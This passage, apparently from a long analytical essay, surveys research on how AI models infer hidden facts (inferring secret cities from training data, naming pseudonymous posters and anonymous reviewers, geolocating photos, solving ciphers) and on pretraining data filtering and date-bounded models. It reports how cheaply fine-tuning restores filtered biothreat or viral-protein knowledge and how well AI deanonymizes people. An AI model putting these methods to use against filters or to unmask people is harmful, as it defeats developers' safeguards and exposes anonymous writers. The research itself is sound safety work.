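GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. On three of them, it was no better at predicting new examples of the training data but still better at stating the hidden fact. This suggests that stronger models infer more from the same material, but two models are weak evidence for a trend, especially as OpenAI may have built and fine-tuned them differently.

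The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 did worse, and it essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. This does not show that clues a model reads during use are safer than clues in its training data, because the experiment did not let the model reason step by step about the examples, as today's systems routinely do.

It is harder to tell whether models would infer a real secret this way. Each hidden city had thousands of examples, all in the same form and all about that city, whereas clues to a submarine's patrol schedule would be a few remarks scattered through billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety, although they noted that the variety of pretraining data might help as well as hinder. Models have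 become far stronger since. But a developer who filters training data most needs to know what a model infers from ordinary pretraining, and fine-tuning on a purpose-built set of examples cannot settle that.

### What the training changes

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) examines how training on a list of distances can give a model knowledge about French food. The researchers repeated some of these tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model with public weights. They used a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. They then compared the model's internal state with and without the add-on.

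In many cases the add-on simply added nearly the same list of numbers to the model's internal state, whatever the text was about. Researchers call such a list a steering vector because adding it pushes the model toward a particular idea. One model had learned to choose the safer of two options in a series of invented situations. The words closest to its steering vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

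Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has an internal representation of a city such as Tokyo, which it uses whenever the city comes up. Training on distances shifts the code name toward that representation. The code name then gives the model access to everything else it has learned about Tokyo, including the food.

On this account, the model infers the hidden fact by connecting a new label to something it had already learned. If that is right, the secrets easiest to infer are links between familiar things, such as which of several well-known ports a submarine uses. A secret that required a new idea, such as an unpublished method of detection, might be harder to infer this way. Nobody has tested that distinction directly, and the explanation comes from one small model, so it may not hold for larger ones.

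When Wang and colleagues attached add-ons to every layer of the model, it almost never stated the hidden cities or functions. With an add-on on a single, well-chosen layer, the model could infer them from the same data. Inspecting the data is therefore not enough to tell whether a model will draw a conclusion from it, because that also depends on how the model is trained.

A model can also make an inference by combining what it learned in training with what it reads in the prompt. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German. Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong. Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these behaviors but contained no conversations.

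The researchers then gave the model a conversation history in one chatbot's manner and asked for its name. GPT-4o could work out from German answers that it was Pangolin. It did badly with the other two chatbots, and the Axolotl conversations made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". A smaller version of the model struggled with all three. The result is modest, but it means that a model can infer a secret even when neither the training data nor the prompt would be enough to reveal it on its own.

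Developers who want to remove every hint have to predict what a model will infer from what remains, and their predictions may be poor. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of a model to name favorite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Although a reviewer would have seen only sports teams in the training data, both copies changed their political answers. They changed in similar ways, with no clear lean. On a scale of 0 to 9, the original model nearly always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, and both copies sometimes gave it a 1. Some of the change may be damage from the training, since the copies often could not explain their answers coherently.

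### Putting a name to an account

AI systems have advanced much further at inferring facts from material supplied to them during use. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from online text with high accuracy. The models mostly relied on clues a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but they made the work much cheaper. By 2025 AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating AI agents, could extract sensitive attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Lermen and colleagues, who describe both results, then tested whether AI could name the person behind an account.

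Nobody can check a guess about the identity of someone who has stayed anonymous, so the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers and gave a description of each user to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and declined to guess about nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

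The agent also identified people whose names really had been withheld. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent named 11 people from the 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, and 9 of the names appeared to be right. The researchers had to judge these matches by hand, so the exact number is uncertain.

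In a larger experiment, researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When their AI method was adjusted so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. Adding many more candidates made the accounts only somewhat harder to find. When 90% of matches had to be correct, the AI method found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Extending the trend, the researchers estimate that it would find about 45% among a million.

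How much a person has written matters more. Another test split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match each user across the sets using only opinions about films. At 90% accuracy, the method matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In most of these tests, the right account was always among the candidates. Someone hunting for a whistleblower usually cannot count on that, and it greatly affects how far to trust a match. Suppose a method correctly names 40% of the people who are among the candidates, wrongly names someone else for 1% of them, and names someone for 1% of the people who are not among the candidates. If everyone being searched for is among the candidates, about 98% of the names are right. If only one person in a hundred is, 10,000 searches produce 40 right names and 100 wrong ones.

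An attacker can demand stronger evidence before naming anyone, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find, their method could find about 9% of those accounts and still be right nine times in ten. That figure is uncertain because it requires no more than about one false match per million people who have no account, and the experiment included only 5,000 such people.

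The success rates probably also overstate the danger to careful users, because people who publicly link their accounts may never have cared much about anonymity and may reveal more in their posts. Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. That seems right for people who have posted for years under one name. But these methods depend on a long trail of personal details, so they are still much less likely to find a person who opens a new account to write one guarded message.

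### One anonymous text

Later in 2026, even a single text could be enough to identify some writers. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text at a time, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples, and asked who had written it. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. It also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

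Nobody had published the reviews, so the model could not have memorized who wrote them. The Chinese technology reporter 一水 (2026) explains in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* that the researchers had access because one of them had helped run the conference's program. Of the five models the report compares on the same reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the most reviewers, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (48.8%), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (37.7%), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (22.3%) and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5.4%).

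The reviews came from 3,342 people, so picking a name at random from the full list would be right about 0.03% of the time. Even the weakest of the five models did far better than that without seeing the list. The result also held beyond a single conference. On 398 private reviews from other academic venues, Fable 5.2 named 56% of the authors.

A model can identify the author of a text only if its pretraining data included other writing by that person, and Iyyer found that accuracy depends on how much was included. The inference therefore combines knowledge stored in the weights with the text the model is given. Someone who has published almost nothing is hard to identify this way, but an academic who has written dozens of papers can hardly withdraw them and would not want to.

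Fable 5.2 failed to name the right author for nearly half of the reviews, and an editor or an angry applicant who trusted a wrong answer would blame an innocent colleague. Users can partly guard against this by asking the model how familiar it is with a person, since its answer helps predict whether it can recognize that person's writing, but people who want someone to blame may not bother to ask.

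### Where a photograph was taken

Photographs contain clues that few people think to hide. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a test of how well models can tell where a photo was taken, lists road markings, vegetation and the style of signs as examples. Its creators removed the location data that cameras often store in files, so a model had to rely on what the picture showed.

*GeoContext* (2026) counted an answer as correct if it was within 1 km of the true location. Claude Opus 5 was correct 52.6% of the time, a Gemini Flash model 51.2%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 25.0%. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen scored 32.6% and 30.6%, although one was about 30 times as large as the other.

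These figures are weaker evidence about a stranger's holiday picture than they seem, because the test also gave the models a reference point near the true location. If that point was less than a kilometer away, a model could succeed just by repeating it. The smaller Qwen model repeated it 42.3% of the time. The two most accurate models did so only 12.2% and 19.2% of the time, so most of their success must have come from something else. A realistic comparison might be a stalker who already knows someone's neighborhood and wants to find the street.

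Other tests understate the danger from general-purpose models. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that specialized location software often succeeds on standard tests because its reference collection includes other pictures by the same photographer. In one example, the software located a test image correctly by matching it to that photographer's other pictures, but missed by thousands of kilometers once they were removed. The tests therefore overstate how well such software reads a landscape, which makes general models seem less threatening by comparison. The shortcut is also a danger to people who post many pictures, because one picture with a known location can help to place the others.

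### Ciphers that nobody had time to solve

In 1809 someone on Napoleon's side sent one of his generals a coded letter, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters that gave the positions of French and allied troops. The letter was publicly available in an online academic archive, but nobody had deciphered it until autumn 2026, when Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

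Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times. Traditional methods would probably have worked too, but they could have taken weeks, and historians had more important things to do. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church said. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

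The letter's coded text was public, and only the difficulty of reading it still kept it secret. Each cipher took weeks of skilled work to break, for a small reward. That changed for most of Tomokiyo's list within about a month. The letter's news did no harm because the troops are long dead, but other secrets that have survived for the same reason may matter more to living people.

Some ciphers on the list remain unsolved, and Tomokiyo thinks they may stay that way for years because there is less data relevant to them. Persistence helps only if the evidence is enough to identify the answer. If a coded message is so short that several readings fit it equally well, more computing time will not show which one the writer meant.

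### Evidence that already exists and evidence that someone must collect

When Dwork and Smith retell the story of Terry Gross's height, they add the condition that people can learn the average height of Lithuanian women only from the database, perhaps because a new study would cost too much. Otherwise, an attacker who was refused access to the database could measure Lithuanian women instead. Keeping a fact hidden therefore depends on both what existing records imply and what an attacker could still measure.

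For the solved cipher, the anonymous reviews and the photographs, all the evidence was already in a text or an image, or in what the model had learned earlier. The hidden facts also never change, so anyone who keeps a copy of a review from 2020 can try again to identify its author with each new model. The reviewers could judge the risk only by the methods of their own time. An author who wants to stay anonymous for 30 years has to predict what AI will be able to infer in 30 years, and cannot take the text back if the prediction is wrong.

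Nobody can infer a submarine's current position from records until sonar or some other sensor detects the submarine, and that information soon goes out of date. The country hiding the submarine can move it, make it quieter or keep hostile sensors away.

A useful test is to imagine a patient expert who has read everything ever written but has no measuring instruments. If the expert could eventually work out the fact, it was protected only by the effort required, which AI is reducing. If not, its protection depends on who can take the measurements, and a model trained on every published document would still lack the answer.

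AI systems can infer some parts of many military secrets but not others. Suppose that posts by sailors' families and a shipyard's purchase orders let an AI system narrow a submarine's departure from a 60-day window to a 2-day one, but don't reveal where it will go. An adversary that wants to follow the submarine out of port now has to wait there for two days instead of two months.

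## Filtering information out of training data

A developer could delete the families' posts and the shipyard's purchase orders from the training data before training a model. At best, this closes the first two routes to a fact, which run through that data. Researchers have tested filtering mainly on whole fields of knowledge, where it works fairly well, but those results may not apply to a single fact about one submarine.

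### How a filter works

Developers first have to decide what counts as unwanted. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data of a series of models, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medical, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. The boundary mostly followed the medical exams they planned to use as tests.

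The next step is to label the data, but a pretraining collection is far too large for people to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, first posted in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) wanted to remove text related to biological threats. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms, which takes little computation. About 92% of the documents passed this check and needed no further review.

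A classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to concern the unwanted topic, can examine the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 labeled examples. A notice that asks people to cover their coughs may contain a listed word such as "pathogens", but the classifier should let it through. The filtering took about a day and a half in total on 80 specialized chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model.

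The developer then removes what the filter flagged. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, while Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. In one version, the model still received medical tokens as input but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced each medical token.

Finally, the researchers train one model on the filtered data and another on the original data, and give both the same tests. The tests have to cover neighboring subjects as well as the unwanted one, since a filter for medicine is more likely to damage a model's knowledge of biology than its knowledge of philosophy.

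### Missed documents and wrongly removed ones

A filter can miss unwanted text or remove harmless text, and reducing one error usually increases the other. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. Suppose such a filter removes 80,000 documents. About 35,000 would be unwanted and 45,000 harmless, and the filter would miss about 700 unwanted documents. If the developer requires stronger evidence before removing a document, the filter will keep more harmless documents but also more unwanted ones.

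Part of the problem is that documents mix subjects. Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Most of the unflagged documents also contained medical tokens, so deleting every document that contained any would remove about 77% of the collection. Filtering individual tokens avoids much of this loss. In Rathi and Radford's tests, it reduced models' medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to their ability in biology.

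It is also hard to tell in advance whether a classifier is good. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, compares six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labeled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless examples. The most accurate method on these examples was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the company's larger models at the time, instructions about what to flag. This was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a small specialized model for the first pass and tried Claude as a second check.

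The second check made the filter worse. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the invented examples. If so, the only reliable way to judge a filter is to train a model on what it lets through, which is expensive.

With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is a modest success. The researchers found no significant loss in other subjects.

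### Models that never studied biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues got a stronger result. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The unfiltered model reached about 50% on a four-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. The questions are fairly harmless, and the researchers used the test as a stand-in for measuring dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of picking a letter from a list. They showed no measured loss in unrelated subjects, although the strictest filter had removed more than 8% of the documents.

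The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back through fine-tuning. This test matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly weakened one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

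But the filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. With the right summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered one did. An additional safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of the topic prevented this, but it failed when the researchers both supplied the text and fine-tuned the model.

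A filtered model with a search engine may therefore be about as informative on an unwanted subject as an unfiltered one, if the material is online.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by training models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to be as bad at medicine as a filtered one, and called the ratio between the two models' training computation a compute slowdown.

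A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Suppose unfiltered models have a loss on medical text of 4.0 after one unit of training computation, 3.6 after 10 units and 3.24 after 100. If a model trained on filtered data for 100 units reaches only 3.6, the slowdown is tenfold, because an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with 10 units.

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold when the researchers removed documents and more than 7,000-fold when they replaced medical tokens with a blank marker. If training the filtered model cost $70,000, an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well would cost about $2,300 in the first case and $10 in the second. The slowdown grew with model size. Waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made the filter roughly ten times less effective.

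The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending a trend line past the data. The computation needed to train a model in the recommended way grows roughly with the square of its size, so an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation would have only about 20 million parameters, fewer than any model in the main series. The slowdown also does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much work to restore the knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took roughly nine times as much medical text as undoing document filtering.

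In other tests, the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. The token-filtered models were slightly worse at biology than the unfiltered model but did as well in subjects further from medicine. When they answered common health questions in their own words, they were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one of them said that a cold is characterized by a lack of heat.

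### Can a model refuse what it does not know?

A developer may want a model to be unable to answer dangerous questions and also to decline them. It seems a model would have to know a subject to recognize questions about it. Research on toxic language supports this, since models that have seen less of it can be harder to train to respond to it properly.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then giving them new examples of both. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

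The researchers' explanation is that a model can detect words it has hardly been trained on, such as medical terms, without understanding them. Toxic language can't be detected this way because it consists largely of words that also appear in harmless sentences.

A model can refuse a whole field by recognizing unfamiliar words, but this does not help it make distinctions within the field. The researchers found that the internal states of small token-filtered models separated neurology from infectious disease poorly, so a developer could not easily get such a model to discuss one and decline the other. Refusing questions about a single secret would presumably be harder still. The question "How long do this submarine's patrols last?" contains no unfamiliar words, so a model that lacks the answer may make one up.

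### How cheaply an attacker can undo a filter

An attack that uses 300 million tokens does not take much computation. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack on O'Brien and colleagues' model would take about 10 hours on a single chip and cost around $50. O'Brien and colleagues also recognize that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more.

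They expect finding suitable text to be the harder part. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and its makers kept it fairly harmless. Someone who wanted dangerous material would need more expertise, although nobody knows how good the material would have to be.

This obstacle largely disappears when the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of protein building blocks instead of text, without data on viral proteins. The largest model had 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and largely preserved performance on other proteins. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. But the models mostly needed data from a particular family of viruses to do well on that family's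 proteins, so controlling access to that data could still help.

Filtering can also be combined with suppression. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medicine experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. With filtering alone, the largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Adding suppression raised this to about 2.1 million.

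A novel's worth of text is far less than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted. The models differed in size, and the tests measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted the wording of medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts. A model can probably learn a field's style long before it learns the content. Claims about how long a filter lasts therefore mean little unless they specify which ability the attacker is trying to restore.

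Even a perfect filter would not guarantee slow relearning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model trained on completely filtered data regains the missing ability in a single step. It also reports that, for one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, transforming the weights without changing the model's behavior raised its accuracy after a later attack by 8.7 percentage points. A model's behavior before an attack therefore does not show how well it will resist one.

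### What developers already filter

Many developers filter their pretraining data in some way but publish few details. When OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, it said it had removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that large companies could certainly do this kind of filtering but were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

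The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes less ambitious filtering, which removed duplicate text, sexual content and unnecessary personal data before training. Filters aimed at individual harms are planned for later models. In biology, filtering is already the usual safeguard for specialized open-weight models. Maiwald and colleagues give two examples, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out large amounts of viral data.

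Filtering also lets a developer offer two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. Since most of a filter's effect comes from the early part of training, the developer could create the fully capable version by adding the missing material near the end, without training a second model from scratch.

### A field of knowledge and a single fact

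The experiments so far used models much smaller than the strongest current ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could produce basic French when prompted with examples, even though OpenAI had filtered non-English web pages out of its training data. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 10 megabytes of French remained, some of it in phrases quoted inside English documents. In one, an English speaker breaks into French to say that he is not an imbecile. Each fragment was tiny, but together they came to about 10 million characters, or as much text as some fifteen novels.

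A filter can search for the vocabulary of French, of medicine, and of many particular events. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse AI safety methods, word lists and blocked websites are well suited to removing specific facts or historical events. To keep a model from learning about a massacre, a government could search for its date and place and remove the matching text. The paper also warns that changing publicly available data could influence other companies' models without those companies knowing.

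Filters can also find some secrets that have no fixed vocabulary. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at OpenAI (*Surprise Masking*, 2026) used a public model to score how unexpected each piece of a training example was, then kept the new model from learning to predict the most unexpected pieces. This method suits passwords and account numbers, which look random to a model that has never seen them. The researchers planted 100 invented private values in computer code and fine-tuned a model on it. An attacker who knew the first three-quarters of a value could recover the rest in 66% of cases without masking and in 2% with the strongest masking. The main weakness was that the method also flagged a lot of harmless code.

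Once every copy of a password is removed from the training data, a model has nothing left to infer it from, because no other text implies it. But the length of a submarine's patrols can be inferred from news of departures and families' posts about homecomings. Such sentences would pass the filter, because they contain no blocklisted words and a public model would not assign them unusually low probability. A model trained on them could then infer the patrol length through out-of-context reasoning.

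Suppose 1,000 news items and posts bear on the patrols. A filter that catches 98% of them leaves 20. A model that lost 98% of the text on medicine would know very little about it, but a person could estimate the length of a patrol from 20 dates. Today's models might not be able to do this from pretraining alone, since the models that identified hidden cities in *Connecting the Dots* trained on about 5,000 examples for each city. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a filtered pretraining collection, so the results for medicine and biological threats are weak evidence about whether filtering could hide such a fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors.

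A single fact is in one way easier to protect than a field of knowledge. If medicine was filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker can train the model on medical textbooks and get an assistant that knows more medicine than the attacker does. But someone who already has a document stating the patrol length has no need to teach it to a model. Relearning is therefore the main threat when filtering out a field of knowledge, but it matters much less for a secret, which is threatened mainly by what the remaining text implies.

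To remove that text, somebody has to tell the developer what to look for. A list of medical terms contains no secrets, but a list of the towns, suppliers and families whose posts reveal a submarine's movements would be very useful to a rival navy.

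## Training a model within a fixed scope

A developer can avoid handling such a list through scoped training, which means choosing what to include instead of what to remove. In its simplest form, the developer sets a boundary, such as a date or a set of libraries, and trains only on material inside it. This keeps out sensitive material beyond the boundary even if nobody knew it was sensitive. In a more recent design, the developer trains on everything but confines the unwanted learning to one part of the network, then deletes that part.

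Stephen Casper, later one of O'Brien's co-authors, argued for narrower models in a 2023 essay, *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*. Developers usually train a model on nearly everything and then fine-tune it to behave well. Casper argued that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model tends to respond and leaves its abilities in place, so a cleverly worded prompt or a little more training can bring them out. Developers also cannot foresee every harmful use, so any list of forbidden subjects will have gaps. Those gaps matter less if the model has only the abilities its job requires. For example, a model that answers questions about phone bills does not need to know virology, and a developer who leaves virology out does not have to predict what someone might do with it.

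### Models that stop at a date

Models trained only on old text are a good test of a boundary because their answers should contain no facts from after the cutoff date, and anyone can check them against a history book. One of the largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model released in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases.

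The researchers built a filter to discard documents containing anachronistic phrases. Even so, when a user asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several New Deal laws, some with the wrong dates. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. Either way, the larger model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

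Leakage occurs when excluded information reaches a model through material that its developers thought was clean. For example, a library may have recorded the wrong date for a document, or a modern editor may have added footnotes to an old book. Transcription is another source. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI software reads scanned pages more accurately than older programs but also tends to insert modern facts that are not on the page.

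Fine-tuning can let in still more. A pretrained model only continues text, so developers teach it to converse, usually with examples written by modern people or models. Levine and colleagues instead took examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they then had one modern model grade talkie's answers and another chat with it to produce more training material. After the grading stage, the smaller version of talkie wrote its answers as listicles.

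Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913. Each answer in its fine-tuning data could contain only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Any number also had to appear in the passage. A program discarded every answer that broke these rules.

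### Measuring what leaked

To test whether such models keep to their cutoffs, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year and those that a modern Google model could not date and explain, which left 1,744. They then asked each historical model whether it knew of each event, what it was and when it happened, and the Google model graded the answers.

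The strict criterion required an answer to give the right year and some correct information not already in the question. The relaxed criterion required only the new information.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before fine-tuning | 1930 | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| talkie, after fine-tuning | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
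| TypewriterLM, after fine-tuning on its larger dataset | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Across all the models tested, the highest figures for later events were 0.1% under the strict criterion (one event out of 1,168, for TypewriterLM) and 0.9% under the relaxed one (about nine out of 1,025, for talkie).

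These figures make the boundaries look tighter than they are, because a model that can't accurately recall most of its permitted training material will also fail to reveal most of any later material that leaked in. TimeCapsuleLLM recalled no later events, but it also failed the strict test on every earlier event, so this result is not evidence that its training data excluded later material. Even talkie, the best of the models, recalled only 34.5% of the earlier events under the strict criterion, although its training data was allowed to cover all of them.

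Under the relaxed criterion, talkie recalled 53.3% of earlier events. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the nine it revealed out of 1,025 (0.9%) imply that roughly 17 (1.7%) had leaked. The true number could easily be higher, because a leaked event may appear in only one stray document, and models learn rare facts badly. It could also be lower, because the relaxed criterion does not require a date, so a few of the nine answers may have been good guesses.

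The way researchers question a model also affects the results. Fine-tuning raised talkie's strict score on earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%, and most of the increase probably reflects knowledge that was already in the weights but that the model did not produce when asked before fine-tuning. Its relaxed score on later events also tripled. Under the strict criterion, a leak doesn't count if the model gets the year wrong, as talkie did with the New Deal.

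Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their probable sources. Harvard's library supplied nearly 98% of the training text, and its catalog sometimes lists a journal under the year it began, so later volumes pass a filter that checks only that year. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 probably leaked from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which leaked into an earlier version of the model, probably came from the journal of the House of Representatives, published since 1789. The cutoff was clear in both cases, but the catalog dates used to apply it were wrong by decades.

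Researchers also measure a model's "surprise" at descriptions of events, meaning how badly it predicts their wording. Levine and colleagues did this for nearly 5,000 events from The New York Times. Average surprise rose after talkie's cutoff, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This is good evidence that the model is missing most of what happened later. But the average could not reveal a single leaked secret, because even 17 familiar events among 1,025 would hardly change it.

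Training a model within a fixed scope seems to work better than telling a modern model to disregard what it knows, even if some excluded material leaks into the training data. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on 900 historical events that Meta's Llama 3.3 could date correctly. The researchers told the model that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. With a plain instruction, the model gave the required "no" 72% of the time. The best prompt, which had the model restate its cutoff and then recall relevant earlier facts, raised this to 89.5%.

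Llama did worse on questions that depended only indirectly on later events, succeeding 39% of the time with the plain instruction and 58.6% with the best prompt. On the same questions, asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning led it to recall the events it was supposed to ignore. These percentages are not directly comparable with the results for historical models, because the tests differ. But a model that fails to disregard one famous event in ten, even with the best available prompt, can't be relied on to keep information hidden.

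### Can a model rediscover what it was denied?

Even a perfectly clean boundary could fail if a model can work out what lies beyond it. Researchers have tested this with things nobody knew at the cutoff date.

Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a standard test of writing short Python programs. The models had supposedly never read about a digital computer. Each prompt included a few sample programs, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than comparable models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the samples. In the most impressive case, talkie saw a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet and wrote one that moved it back, by changing a plus sign to a minus.

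Levine and colleagues suggest that talkie understood the idea of reversing an operation. That may be right, but 100 attempts could also plausibly produce a one-character change by chance. Either way, a few examples in the prompt supplied nearly everything the model needed to write a little Python, which the boundary had kept out of its training data.

Modern physics is a harder test. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on texts written before 1900. The Chinese science journalist 张 (2026) reports in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* that Hla helped the model by giving it observations that physicists could already make at the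 time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity.

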